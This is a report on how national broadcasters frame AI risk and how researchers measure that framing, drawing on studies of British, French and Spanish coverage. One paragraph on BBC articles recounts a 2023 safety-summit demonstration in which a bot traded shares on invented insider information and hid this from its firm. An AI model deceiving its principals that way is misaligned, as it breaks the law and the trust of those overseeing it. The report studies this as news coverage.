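# How national broadcasters frame AI risk, and whether it shapes policy

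## What are framing and agenda-setting, and why study broadcasters?

Framing and agenda-setting are ideas from communication research about how news affects what people think and what governments do. Agenda-setting concerns how much coverage an issue gets, and framing concerns how journalists present it. Researchers developed both ideas by studying elections, wars and other political news, and now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). One country's bulletins may present AI mainly as a danger and another's mainly as a source of growth. Some governments police the use of personal data closely but pay much less attention to the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. This report examines whether differences in the news help explain differences in the law. The answer depends on a few terms that people often use loosely.

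### What a frame is

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing an issue as selecting some aspects of it and making them more prominent to promote a particular account of it. That account can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral charge and American support for the other side as the remedy. Many frames do only some of these things, and a single sentence can do several.

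A frame's omissions matter as much as what it includes. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions first with war probably to follow. Leading politicians did not argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists, by their ordinary standards, did not treat it as news. The public heard little about it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. A remedy for AI risk that no prominent politician proposes could be left out of the news in the same way.

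The best-known evidence that wording alone can change a choice is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the first programme as saving 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it, but 22 per cent did when they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die.

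Two news stories about AI almost never differ only in how they present the same facts. A bulletin about human extinction and one about leaked medical records, for example, report different facts. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, object to calling such differences framing. They argue that comparing a story about financial risks with one about social consequences measures the effect of different content, and that so broad a concept of framing would include most of what researchers already call persuasion. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar similarly argue that the word now covers so many media effects that it explains very little.

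Entman's definition withstands the objection because it counts selection as framing. It is also more useful for comparing countries, whose coverage differs mostly in what broadcasters select. But it can make differences in events look like differences in framing. A broadcaster may seem preoccupied with privacy in a given year simply because its country had a large data scandal.

### What agenda-setting is

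Agenda-setting is the process by which heavy coverage of an issue makes people or governments treat it as important. In the founding study, on the 1968 American presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) compared the problems that uncommitted voters in one community thought most important with those their news sources covered most, and the two lists matched.

A match between media and public priorities at one moment does not show who influenced whom, since editors may have been following their readers. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*, published a decade later, says the many imitations produced "considerable confusion", with researchers divided over the direction of cause and over whether television or newspapers had more power. Studies that follow people over time provide more persuasive evidence. Bruinsma, Fredén and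 colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, cite Swedish research by Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck, who found that issues with more coverage in traditional news media tended to become more important to the public over time, but found no such effect for issues low on the media agenda.

Researchers disagree about whether framing is separate from agenda-setting. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how the field grew to include the attributes of an issue as well as its prominence, which brought it closer to framing. McCombs treated framing as a refined form of agenda-setting. Scheufele and Tewksbury disagree because they think the two work through different mental processes. In their view, agenda-setting makes an issue easier to recall, while framing persuades people that one consideration bears on another, as when a report leads viewers to judge a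 tax by its effect on unemployment. They summarize the difference as whether people think about an issue versus how they think about it.

Scheufele and Tewksbury suggest, partly as conjecture, that mere exposure may be enough for agenda-setting, while framing usually needs some attention. On this view, someone who half-hears the evening news while cooking could come away believing AI is a big issue without taking in what kind of issue it is. An experiment they discuss gave the idea only mixed support.

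### Three agendas and the routes between them

Researchers distinguish the media agenda (the issues that news organisations cover most) from the public agenda (the issues that people consider most important) and the policy agenda (the issues that a government or legislature is actively working on). In the familiar account, broadcasters cover an issue, voters start to worry about it, and legislators respond. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, point out that communication scholars have mostly studied how coverage affects the public and assumed that policy follows.

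Coverage might also reach officials directly, without any change in public opinion. The political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed American policy insiders for a 1984 study, thought this effect was small. His sources already had more information than they could handle, and they valued the media mainly as a way for specialists to keep in touch. In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued for a larger effect, in which coverage and official attention can reinforce each other. Jones and Michelle Wolfe later compared the media to an amplifier that helps busy institutions judge which signals deserve attention. Wolfe's own work suggests this influence is limited, since media attention affected how fast a bill became law but had no direct effect on whether it did.

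Policy can also shape news coverage, because reporters cover the strategies governments announce, the summits they hold and the bills they publish. Entman's *Projections of Power* (2003) describes American foreign-policy news as a cascade, in which frames pass from the White House to other Washington elites, then to the media and finally to the public. In *Mass Media as a Source of Public Responsiveness*, Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien (2019) found that newspaper coverage closely matched policy in one area, defence spending. They counted phrases about rising or falling spending in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1980 to 2015 and compared the yearly balance with actual budgets. The correlation was 0.56, and coverage indicated the wrong direction of change in only 7 of 36 years. They interpreted this as coverage following policy. That is the natural interpretation for a budget,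 though the correlation alone cannot rule out that coverage also influenced spending.

Media coverage, public opinion and policy can also affect one another in loops. Wolfe and colleagues describe how rising crime in the United States in the mid-1980s led to coverage and public concern, which led to new policy and then more coverage. The cycle continued after the crime rate had stopped rising. When government moves policy in one direction, the public also tends to want less movement in that direction. A country with strict AI rules might therefore have a public that is calm about AI, and a survey taken at that point would make it look as if public concern had not prompted the rules.

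Politicians do not always start the debate, either. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 opinion pieces about AI in leading Swedish newspapers and found that academics had written 31 of them, company representatives 15 and politicians 14. They conclude, tentatively, that academics lead the Swedish debate. But one would expect to find professors on opinion pages, and television newsrooms choose whom to feature differently. Finding out which agenda changes first requires statistical tests of timing, and for AI those tests need data covering a long period.

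### One leak, three bulletins

In this invented example, a company runs its country's most popular chatbot. For two days, it leaves 400,000 conversations, some about illness and debt, on a server open to anyone with the address. The company had promised to delete these conversations after a month. An outside researcher discovers the exposed server before the company does, and points out that the company is also building a far more powerful system. A hospital group that had used the chatbot to shorten its telephone queues suspends the service. Foreign competitors start calling the company's other customers.

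A fear-centred bulletin, which organises the story around threat, might run:

> Criminals could be reading 400,000 private conversations tonight after a security failure at the country's biggest chatbot company. The company failed to notice for two days. The researcher who found the hole says the company is now building a far more powerful system, and asks who will be able to control it.

A privacy-centred bulletin, organised around personal data, surveillance and individual rights:

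> The country's biggest chatbot company kept 400,000 conversations that it had promised to delete. Some describe users' illnesses and debts. For two days, anyone with the right address could read them.

And an opportunity-centred one, organised around growth, national competitiveness or better services:

> The country's leading AI company has lost a showcase customer because of a data leak. The hospital group that used its chatbot to shorten telephone queues suspended the service today, and foreign competitors are already approaching its other clients.

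Entman's four functions show how far apart these are.

| | Fear-centred | Privacy-centred | Opportunity-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Crime now, perhaps loss of control later | Strangers could read intimate information | A useful service has stopped and a national company is losing ground |
| Cause | A company building faster than it can secure | A company that kept what it should have deleted | A security lapse, with rivals ready to exploit it |
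| Judgement | Reckless | A broken promise | Embarrassing but fixable |
| Policy that looks natural | Safety tests or licences before release | Deletion duties, fines, compensation | Security grants, common standards, few new burdens |

Every sentence in the three bulletins is true of the invented case. But someone who saw only the privacy-centred one would not know about the more powerful system, so a law on testing such systems would seem unnecessary to them. Each bulletin leaves viewers to infer the remedy, which is one reason why a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on an audience. Another is that people mix frames. Scheufele and Tewksbury cite research on the September 11 attacks in which audiences combined parts of a "war" frame and a "crime" frame instead of adopting either.

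If a producer cuts the last sentence of the fear-centred version to save time, it becomes a crime story, and the obvious remedy is police work. Fear-centred coverage includes stories about fraud, mass unemployment and extinction, which suggest quite different laws. A country's AI news could be very frightening and still include almost nothing that would lead viewers to ask for rules on catastrophic risk.

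### Catastrophic risk, agentic risk and data protection

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI contributes to mass casualties or to a lasting loss of human control. Agentic risk is the risk of harm from the actions of AI systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, such as a program that reads a user's email, books travel and pays for it. These systems may send money to the wrong account or delete files they were supposed to sort, and a small early mistake can affect every later step before a person checks the work.

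Data-protection harms usually involve a person whose information someone collected, kept or exposed, and an organisation responsible for it. The law can give that person rights, and a regulator can investigate afterwards and impose a fine. There is no victim yet to complain about catastrophic risk, and a penalty after the event would be of little use, so rules have to work beforehand, through testing or limits on what a developer may build or release. Agentic risk falls between the two, because it has individual victims but responsibility may be split between the user who gave the instruction, the company that built the system and the business whose website it acted on.

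The categories overlap. When an AI agent forwards a patient's records to a stranger, its action causes a data-protection harm, which existing privacy law would probably cover. But that law would hardly apply to an agent that crashed a company's payment system without touching personal data.

Researchers often sort risks by when they might occur instead. In the Swedish newspaper study, coders marked each piece as containing no risk, a short-term risk or a long-term risk, with long-term covering both hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence. This suits a debate in which the two camps call themselves near-term and long-term, but it assumes that a catastrophe must be far off. Agents that make mistakes today would fall in the short-term group with biased software and job losses, so researchers couldn't count them separately.

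### Three kinds of broadcaster

A national broadcaster is a television or radio organisation with a nationwide news audience. A public service broadcaster, such as the BBC in Britain, has a legal duty to serve the public and usually receives public funding, and its newsroom should be independent of government. A state-run broadcaster, such as China Central Television, answers to the government or ruling party, which can decide what it reports. A commercial broadcaster, such as ABC, CBS or NBC in the United States, is funded by advertising or subscriptions.

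Real organisations do not fit neatly into these types. Britain has commercial channels with public service obligations, and independence is a matter of degree. According to the ACE Project, a reference work on elections, the BBC once had a "14-day rule" that barred coverage of any issue within two weeks of a parliamentary debate on it.

What a match between news and policy means depends on the type of broadcaster. Where a ruling party directs both the bulletins and the regulators, the two should agree, so their agreement is not evidence that news influences policy. Commercial broadcasters are under pressure from their audiences instead. Gaebler, Westwood and colleagues, in *No News Is Good News?*, used language models to classify nearly a million segments from the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC between 1968 and 2019. Over a few decades, the networks doubled the time they gave to advertisements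 and soft news and halved the time for political issues. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so they show nothing about AI coverage, but they do show how little time a half-hour American bulletin has for a complicated risk. A reporter with ninety seconds will probably have time for only one frame.

### Does broadcasting still matter?

Broadcast television news still reaches most people in Britain, but online news now reaches more. *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, reports that 76 per cent of people aged 16 and over see broadcast television news in a month, while 82 per cent get news from online sources, including 60 per cent from social media. These shares vary with age. Television news, including on-demand viewing, reaches 90 per cent of people aged 75 or older and 69 per cent of those aged 16 to 24. Online news reaches 92 per cent of people under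 35 and 47 per cent of the over-75s.

Among people who use broadcast television for news, 65 per cent rate it highly for trust, almost the same share as for printed newspapers. The figure for social media and video-sharing platforms is 39 per cent. Television's position seems stronger for political news than for news in general. Among people who knew about elections in the areas that Ofcom (2026) surveyed, 62 per cent had seen news about them on television and only a third online. Broadcasters also reach some of the online audience. In Ofcom's 2025 figures, 59 per cent of adults who went directly to news organisations' websites and apps used BBC News, nearly three times the share for any other outlet.

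American figures are older and harder to compare. Gaebler and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which television news outweighed online news by five to one. This need not contradict the six-point lead for online news in Britain, because Ofcom counts any news that a person has seen or heard in the past month, even by accident. American television also does not address one national public. The same group cites an estimate that 17 per cent of Americans experience partisan segregation through their television news, against about 4 per cent online.

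Print has shrunk most, with monthly readership of printed newspapers in Great Britain falling from 41 per cent of adults in 2019 to 21 per cent in 2026. Most published research on AI coverage still measures newspapers and news websites, whose text is easier to collect. Broadcasters have therefore been studied less, although they reach more people, and a finding about newspapers can at best suggest how a broadcaster covered the same story.

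### The question

Do differences in framing predict differences in regulatory emphasis, meaning how much binding law, enforcement and official attention a government gives to one risk compared with others? If they do, countries whose news focuses on privacy should put more of their effort into data protection, and countries whose news focuses on loss of control should do more about catastrophic risk. This pattern wouldn't show that framing causes policy, because a country's history with surveillance or the size of its AI industry could shape both its news and its laws.

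Comparing European broadcasters poses a further difficulty because their countries share much of their law. Bruinsma and colleagues describe a Swedish parliament that has said fairly little about AI while the European Union makes the rules. Swedish news could influence how strictly Swedish authorities enforce those rules or what ministers argue for in Brussels, but it cannot explain why Sweden and its neighbours have the same regulation.

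## How is the framing of a news broadcast measured?

To compare countries' news with their laws, researchers first have to turn bulletins into numbers, usually through content analysis. They choose programmes, get transcripts, define categories, use people or software to code each item (assign it to a category), check that different coders agree, and count the items in each category. Choices made along the way affect the result, so two careful studies of the same bulletins can disagree about which frame dominates.

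### Choosing what to sample

News coverage often comes in bursts. France's national broadcasting archive, the Institut national de l'audiovisuel (INA), studied coverage of the blue Stars of David that appeared on walls in autumn 2023 as part of a foreign influence operation. Pettineo (2025) reports in *Datajournalisme* that half of the coverage over 17 days came on two of those days. A researcher who sampled every fifth day could have missed both. Collecting every item over a long period avoids this problem if software can find the relevant ones.

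Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, collected two years of articles from eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. They searched for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents but left out "AI" and "KI" because those abbreviations also matched things like authors' initials. The search returned 2,594 articles. A tool that only counts mentions would have kept them all, but the coders discarded 1,006 because they contained no storyline about AI. Some of these were event tips, and others merely mentioned that a company worked in the field.

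### Searching American television

The GDELT Television Explorer searches the closed captions of television news recordings in the Internet Archive, which go back to 2009. According to the GDELT Project's *The New Television Explorer Launches!*, the tool divides each broadcast into 15-second clips and calculates the percentage of a station's clips that contain the search term at least once. Users can also search for a second word near the first, in which case the tool also checks the clips immediately before and after, covering 45 seconds in all.

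If a half-hour bulletin of 120 clips carries a two-minute story about a new AI model, the story fills eight clips, or 6.7 per cent of the bulletin. If the reporter says "artificial intelligence" in three of those clips and "the system" in the rest, the Explorer's figure is 2.5 per cent. A passing joke about AI also counts the same as 15 seconds of a serious interview. These errors probably stay about the same size on one channel from month to month, so the tool is better at showing trends than at comparing channels whose presenters talk differently.

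Advertising adds some noise to caption data. The GDELT Project's *Behind The Scenes* reports that 82.5 per cent of airtime across 1.1 million broadcasts had captions. Most of the uncaptioned time was advertising, but so was about a tenth of the captioned time, and a commercial for a chatbot can be mistaken for news about AI. People write most captions, which makes them more accurate than automatic transcripts, though often less complete.

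The Explorer finds words that occur together but does not identify what the speaker was claiming. In CJR's *The F-Word*, the data journalists Dhrumil Mehta and Aisvarya Chandrasekar counted how often three American cable channels mentioned Donald Trump alongside words linked to fascism. MSNBC had done so 3,032 times since 2022, about 3.5 times as often as CNN. Mehta and Chandrasekar warn that this does not mean the channels were calling Trump a fascist, since some segments were, for example, about his admiration for authoritarian leaders. Similarly, a clip containing both "AI" and "extinction" might show a scientist's warning or a guest mocking such warnings.

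Access has also been a problem. The GDELT Project's *Television News Visual Explorer* describes work to bring its television tools back online after a cyberattack on the Internet Archive in October 2024. In June 2026, the project's *A First Glimpse At A New Era In Data-Driven Journalism* reported an early test of a different kind of search, which counts how many seconds a word is visible on screen. The project has also produced automatic transcripts of uncaptioned news from 50 countries and plans to make them searchable. That would make it much easier to compare countries, which otherwise requires combining national archives that work in different ways.

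### Searching French television and radio

INA's public website, data.ina.fr, covers 16 French outlets. Alquier and Lemarchand (2024) explain in *IA x INA* that one program transcribes the speech, another picks out the names of people and places, and a third distinguishes men's voices from women's. Automation is the only practical option at this scale, since they estimate that transcribing INA's 30 million hours of recordings by hand would take 100,000 person-years.

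The site combines the evening bulletins of five television channels, the output of four rolling news channels from 6 a.m. to midnight, and the morning programmes of seven radio stations. The rolling channels alone produce 72 hours a day, compared with perhaps three hours for the evening bulletins, so any total for all 16 outlets is a very poor measure of the bulletins. The site lets users compare formats, and national bulletins are best examined separately.

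JournalismAI's *Mapping 10 years of French broadcast news* lists some known errors. For instance, the software confused the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle with the former president, and the site now marks such cases with a warning icon. Coverage of some topics rose because journalists specialised in them, without a corresponding change in events. A channel that appoints an AI correspondent will probably report more on AI regardless of events.

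Word counts can reveal a frame when competing frames come with different words. In the INA research that Pettineo describes, the 16 outlets used "féminicide" nearly 30 times as often in 2024 as "crime passionnel" (crime of passion). The older term presents a man's killing of his partner as an outburst of feeling, while the newer one presents it as violence against women. Few disputes about AI have such distinct terms. A broadcaster can say "AI safety" in a story about extinction or in one about a faulty car. Alquier and Lemarchand recommend the site for spotting trends but say it does not replace in-depth research, for which INA gives scholars access to the recordings.

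### Defining the categories

*A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) criticizes some studies for claiming to identify frames but producing a list of topics. "Health care" is a topic, while "Hospitals are handing patients' records to companies that nobody supervises" is a frame because it names a cause and implies a remedy.

Researchers can start with a fixed list of frames or identify frames as they read. A fixed list can miss what is new about a technology, but frames drawn from one sample are hard to compare with those from other studies. Graves-Sandriman proposes a compromise in which researchers identify frames within four fixed categories. These are Conceptualization (what the technology is), Newness (how novel it seems), User Experience (what it is like to use), and Evaluation (whether it is good or bad).

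She tried the model on British newspaper and web articles, 248 about big data and 240 about generative AI. Both sets presented the technology as advanced and revolutionary, but the big data articles were mainly concerned with privacy and the generative AI articles with misinformation and the threat to human existence. The choice of search term can therefore strongly affect which fear a study finds. If researchers searched for "big data" in one country and "generative AI" in another, they could mistake the effect of the search terms for a national difference.

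None of her four categories is devoted to causes or remedies, which make up half of Entman's definition of a frame and matter most for law. Zai and colleagues come closer with a fixed list of six frames, one of which, public accountability, covers regulation and responsibility. The others are boon and bane, progress, scientific and technical uncertainty, economic consequences, and ethics and morality. For the boon and bane, progress and economic frames, coders also recorded whether an item was favourable or critical.

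Their frames only partly match the categories of fear, privacy and opportunity. Extinction belongs to the critical side of the boon and bane frame, job losses to the critical side of economic consequences, and privacy concerns to the critical side of progress. The favourable side of progress covers AI's everyday usefulness. Coverage dominated by the progress frame could be cheerful or full of data scandals, so the positions matter as much as the frames.

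### Checking that coders agree

If two people reading the same item often see different frames, the frame counts depend on who did the coding. The percentage of items on which coders agree overstates how reliable the coding is, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this.

Suppose two coders sort 100 items into privacy and catastrophe. They agree on 80, and each uses the two categories equally often. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would both say "privacy" a quarter of the time and both say "catastrophe" another quarter, so they would agree on half the items. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

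κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

When a frame is rare, kappa can be low even though coders agree on most items. If each coder labels only 10 of the 100 items "catastrophe", and they pick the same item only five times, they agree on 90 items, more than before. But chance agreement is now 82 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa falls to 0.44. Zai and colleagues used a different coefficient, devised by Robert Brennan and Dale Prediger, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of categories. It gives 0.8 for the same coding. Both coders chose "catastrophe" for only five of the 15 items that at least one of them labelled that way. Whichever coefficient it uses, a study of catastrophic risk should report agreement on that category separately.

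Zai and colleagues trained 11 coders over several rounds, adjusting the instructions as they went. In the final test, on 110 articles, the agreement coefficient was 0.70 for frames and 0.72 for who was speaking, which they considered satisfactory. With six to ten categories, a coefficient of 0.70 means that coders agree on about three in four decisions. Random disagreements tend to cancel out in a large sample, but systematic ones do not, and they are a particular danger when each language has its own coders. For example, if the German-speaking team is quicker to identify a privacy frame, German coverage will appear more focused on privacy than it is.

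### Counting items or minutes

Suppose a month of bulletins contains six privacy items of one minute each and four catastrophe items of four minutes each. Privacy accounts for 60 per cent of the items but 27 per cent of the airtime (6 of 22 minutes). Researchers could therefore truthfully report that the broadcaster concentrates on privacy or on catastrophe, depending on whether they count items or minutes.

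Counting items shows how often editors thought a subject worth including, and counting minutes shows how much viewers heard about it. Both figures are shares of AI coverage, which may be tiny. Those 22 minutes would be under 3 per cent of a month of half-hour bulletins. A broadcaster that gives AI ten times as long could devote a smaller share of that time to catastrophe and still spend far more minutes on it.

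### People, word lists, topic models and language models

Zai and colleagues also analysed their articles with software to check whether its results matched their coders'. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, whatever their meaning. Theirs also estimated whether the language was positive or negative. Two of the researchers matched each of the model's 100 topics to a frame by looking at the topic's 15 most typical words. For example, they assigned the topic with "firm", "investor", "boom", "venture" and "nvidia" to the economic optimism frame. A second program identified the people and organisations named as the subjects of sentences.

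| | Human coders | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Progress frame | 35.5% | 29.6% |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty frame | 16% | 8.3% |
| Economic consequences frame | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| Journalists, as share of speakers | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Politicians, as share of speakers | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The coders and the software ranked the frames in roughly the same order, with progress first and ethics last, but they disagreed about who was speaking. The software missed most journalists because they frame a subject without being named in the text. It overcounted politicians because it couldn't distinguish speakers from people the article only mentioned. In the progress and economic frames, the coders found mostly favourable positions, while the software found mostly critical ones. The topic model judged tone from combinations of words, and even a favourable article about AI detecting cancer contains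 many grim words.

Word lists are simpler. Graves-Sandriman searched for 235 words and phrases, grouped by theme, then checked the matches in context and removed, for example, those that an article negated or questioned. This deals with the problem in the cable-news count but requires a lot of reading. She argues, fairly, that software counts words more accurately than people do, but deciding what a word means in context is still a judgement. She did the coding alone, so there is no agreement statistic to show how often another reader would have made the same judgements.

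Language models can follow written instructions much as a human coder does, and can take the whole item into account. Gaebler and colleagues used one to classify nearly a million American news segments. Zai and colleagues thought such models might overcome some of the topic model's failings but worried that they would need a lot of training data and make the process less transparent. Training data is now less of a worry, because current models can apply category definitions without further training. Transparency is still a problem, since a company can change or withdraw a model, making the study impossible to repeat. A model can also make the same mistake thousands of times. Researchers therefore still need people to code a sample in every language they study, and should report how well the model agrees with them.

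### Why newspapers and websites stand in for broadcasts

Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 studies published between 2020 and 2025. The great majority analysed text. Only four looked at images, and one of those covered three Spanish television channels. Twenty-three of the 55 used only English-language media, typically large newspapers such as the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*.

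Convenience explains much of this. Zai and colleagues used a keyword search to download their articles from a commercial database. Graves-Sandriman did the same with another database and set its filters to exclude news transcripts. Someone studying bulletins has to find recordings, transcribe them and work out where each item begins and ends.

A transcript records the words of a bulletin but omits much of what viewers see and hear. If a presenter reads a neutral sentence about a new AI model over footage of a marching robot, a coder working from the text will mark the item as neutral. Transcripts also omit tone of voice and, unless someone records it, the running order. Opening the programme with an item about AI makes the subject seem more important than running the same item just before the weather. The treatment of guests can be partly measured. The Brown Institute's *Announcing the Launch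 of the Stanford Cable TV News Analyzer* presents a tool that measures how long people appear on screen on American cable news. The tool can show how much time a company's chief executive gets compared with a critic, but not how the interviewer treated them.

Broadcasters' websites are easy to search, but their text will tend to overstate how much a broadcaster tells its television audience about AI, and probably how varied that coverage is. A website has room for a long explainer on AI safety that would never make a half-hour bulletin, and it can carry dozens of technology stories in a week when the evening news has none. Web text may also make catastrophic risk look more prominent than it was on air, if editors put speculative stories online and use the bulletin for events such as that day's data leak. Coding a few weeks of web and television coverage from the same broadcaster would show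 how large the difference is. A study of several countries would need to do this in each one.

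## How do European broadcasters present AI risk?

Be Broadcast, a public relations firm, analysed more than 80,000 items of AI coverage on British television and radio over eight months for a white paper called *Mission Control: The AI Conversation*. The firm has a commercial interest in the subject because it helps clients get on air. Prolific North's trade-press summary, *80,000 mentions and most are negative*, reports that the firm classed 52 per cent of the coverage as alarmist, citing words such as "apocalypse" and "threat", and 18 per cent as driven by opportunity. Jobs were the most common storyline, followed by scams and deepfakes (faked images, audio or video of real people) at 14 per cent.

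Josh Wheeler, the firm's founder, says brands have a critical role in showing how AI is used positively, which is close to the service his firm provides. The firm also found that about one in ten segments ended with a clear call to action, but this measure suits advertising better than news, because reporters don't normally end that way. None of this makes the 52 per cent wrong, but a firm looking for clients gains if broadcast coverage seems gloomy. "Alarmist" is also a judgement, since a report that AI-assisted fraud is rising can be both alarming and accurate.

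Prolific North gives no coding method, no definition of "alarmist" and no test of whether two coders would agree. It also calls the 80,000 items both "segments" and "mentions". An hour-long phone-in about AI and jobs might be one segment but contain sixty mentions, so talk radio could dominate the total if the firm counted mentions. The items average about 330 a day, so software presumably did most of the classifying, and it may have counted dismissals of a threat as alarmist.

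The white paper's most relevant claim about catastrophic risk is that national television and radio set the agenda by presenting AI as an existential risk or a flashpoint. Talk stations such as LBC and TalkTV then turn the headlines into debates, and regional radio mostly follows. Prolific North gives no percentage for this claim, and a "flashpoint" could be anything from a strike to a row over exam cheating. The published percentages cover more immediate worries, which suggest policies on job protection and fraud policing more than tests of powerful models. Showing that national programmes set the agenda would also require evidence that they covered stories first, which an eight-month total cannot provide.

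AI coverage varied across the UK in ways the national average doesn't show. Scottish stations often presented AI as an economic opportunity, while those in the North West of England linked it to jobs and industry. Stations in Northern Ireland and the South West hardly covered it. All these regions have largely the same AI policy, made in London.

### The BBC's website

Two studies of the BBC's news website found a less gloomy mix of coverage, though both use old articles and neither examined the BBC's broadcasts. For *Unraveling generative AI in BBC News*, Lao and You searched the site for "generative AI" on 24 January 2024 and got 290 results. They removed 139 that were not articles, including radio and video, along with 71 irrelevant articles and two duplicates. They then sorted the sentences in the remaining 78 articles into categories they developed as they read.

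One study of European broadcasters lists eight kinds of AI risk: misuse, misinformation, copyright infringement, loss of creativity, job displacement, bias, companies exaggerating what their AI can do, and environmental damage. It also lists six kinds of benefit, such as lower costs and higher productivity. It gives an example of each but doesn't count how often each appeared, so it doesn't show whether the BBC wrote more about misinformation or about electricity use.

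The list includes neither privacy nor extinction, although the articles touched on both. One article reported a provisional decision by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, about the company behind Snapchat. Lao and You classified a quotation from it under the industry's efforts to understand the current state of AI. Another article quoted Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's technology chief, who told the BBC that bias was a more pressing concern than a future AI takeover. They classified that quotation under negative evaluations of AI.

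A third article described a demonstration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, in which a bot used invented insider information to buy shares illegally and did not tell the firm. Apollo Research, which ran the test, said the model had deceived its users without being told to. This is a clear case of agentic risk, but Lao and You put it under "misuse and abusive use", along with children making indecent images of other children. Their categories suit their purpose, which was to work out what people need to know about generative AI. But anyone who took the eight risks as a list of what the BBC had covered would wrongly conclude that it had ignored loss of control.

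*Media Representations of AI* (Leotescu, 2026) examines 60 written articles from the BBC site's AI section, published in December 2023 and January 2024. Of these, 23 covered research and development, eight particular uses of AI tools, six regulation and five the effect on jobs. Leotescu did not count positive and negative articles, but she describes the health coverage as mainly about benefits and quotes seven headlines to support this, including one about a hospital in Ipswich using AI to detect lung cancer. Transport stories were similar, with AI spotting potholes and keeping deer off railway lines. The negative articles dealt with deepfakes, cybercrime, surveillance and privacy, and none of the headlines she quotes warns of extinction.

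Many of the cheerful health and transport stories came from the BBC's local pages. A hospital trial is an easy local story, with a named place, a doctor to interview and often a press release. This may explain part of the gap between the website and Be Broadcast's count, in which regional radio covered AI mainly when scams or local job stories broke. The two counts also differ in period, coders and definitions, so the gap is weak evidence that the BBC is more alarming on air than online.

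Leotescu also read the comments under some articles. A story about fears that Britain was unprepared for deepfakes in a general election drew 1,756 comments. In several of the highest-rated comments, readers used the story to attack the government of the day, and one suggested that a deepfake prime minister would do a better job.

### France: seven times as many mentions

INA's *Baromètre data.ina.fr de l'actualité, édition 2025* (Bayet, Poirot et al., 2025) found that people on 16 French television and radio outlets said "IA" or "intelligence artificielle" seven times as often after ChatGPT's launch as before it. It compared equal periods before and after 30 November 2022, with the later period ending in December 2024. Because the figure is a total for all 16 outlets, it mostly reflects the rolling news channels.

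Schedule changes cannot explain much of a sevenfold rise, because they affected only a small part of total airtime. France 3 dropped its national evening edition in August 2023, and France 2 doubled the length of its bulletin in September 2024.

INA's figure measures attention to AI, not framing. Suppose a channel mentioned AI ten times a week before ChatGPT, five of them in reports about danger, and seventy times a week later. If five mentions were still in reports about danger, their share would have fallen from half to 7 per cent. If all sixty extra mentions were about danger, the share would have risen to 93 per cent. INA's figure would show the same sevenfold rise in both cases.

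A sevenfold rise can also start from a low base. Neither "IA" nor "intelligence artificielle" is among the 100 words and phrases that INA found most common on air in 2024. *Baromètre data.ina.fr de l'actualité, édition 2026* (Pettineo, Bidon and Demouge, 2026) does not update the AI comparison, but its list for 2025 has no AI term either. French viewers heard more often about trains (29th) and Christmas (98th). Wars, budgets and elections still filled most of the news, and a minister who judged public concern by the evening news would have had little reason to put AI first.

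### Spain: ten years of one bulletin

A Spanish study comes closer to measuring framing, because people read the items. In *La evolución de la cobertura informativa sobre la inteligencia artificial*, Martín Martín, Sedano and Blanco (2025) studied the two main daily news programmes of the public broadcaster TVE, at 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. They searched Verba Volant, a free tool from the Spanish civic group Civio that stores transcripts of TVE's news, for "IA", "inteligencia artificial" and "ChatGPT". They removed duplicates by hand, which left 426 items from 2014 to 2023.

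The bulletins carried at most 20 items a year that mentioned AI until 2016, between 39 and 50 a year from 2017 to 2022, and 126 in 2023. The average item also got longer, from under 90 seconds in the early years to 150 seconds in 2023. The 2023 items total 315 minutes, or about 26 seconds for each of some 730 bulletins. This overstates the time spent on AI, because some items mentioned it only in passing.

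The number of news items in Spain grew about two and a half times from 2022 to 2023, far below the sevenfold rise INA found in France. The gap does not necessarily reflect less interest in Spain, because Martín Martín and colleagues counted news items while INA counted spoken words, and one long studio discussion can add dozens of words to INA's count.

The most common subjects in 2023 were the economy (30 items), science and technology (29), and health (20), followed by politics and legislation. Science and technology had dominated the early years, and in 2020 the pandemic brought stories about hospital robots and drug research, which Martín Martín and colleagues describe as optimistic. Legislation became more visible in 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, though the study doesn't examine whether the coverage or the negotiations came first.

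Coders also marked each item as positive if it stressed benefits or advances, negative if it stressed risks or threats, or neutral. The positive and negative categories nearly match opportunity-centred and fear-centred framing, and the data cover ten years of bulletins from TVE, a public broadcaster. The article describes how TVE's coverage grew and draws conclusions about length, genre, subject, sources and geography, but it reports no results for this coding, so readers can't tell whether the coverage became more negative.

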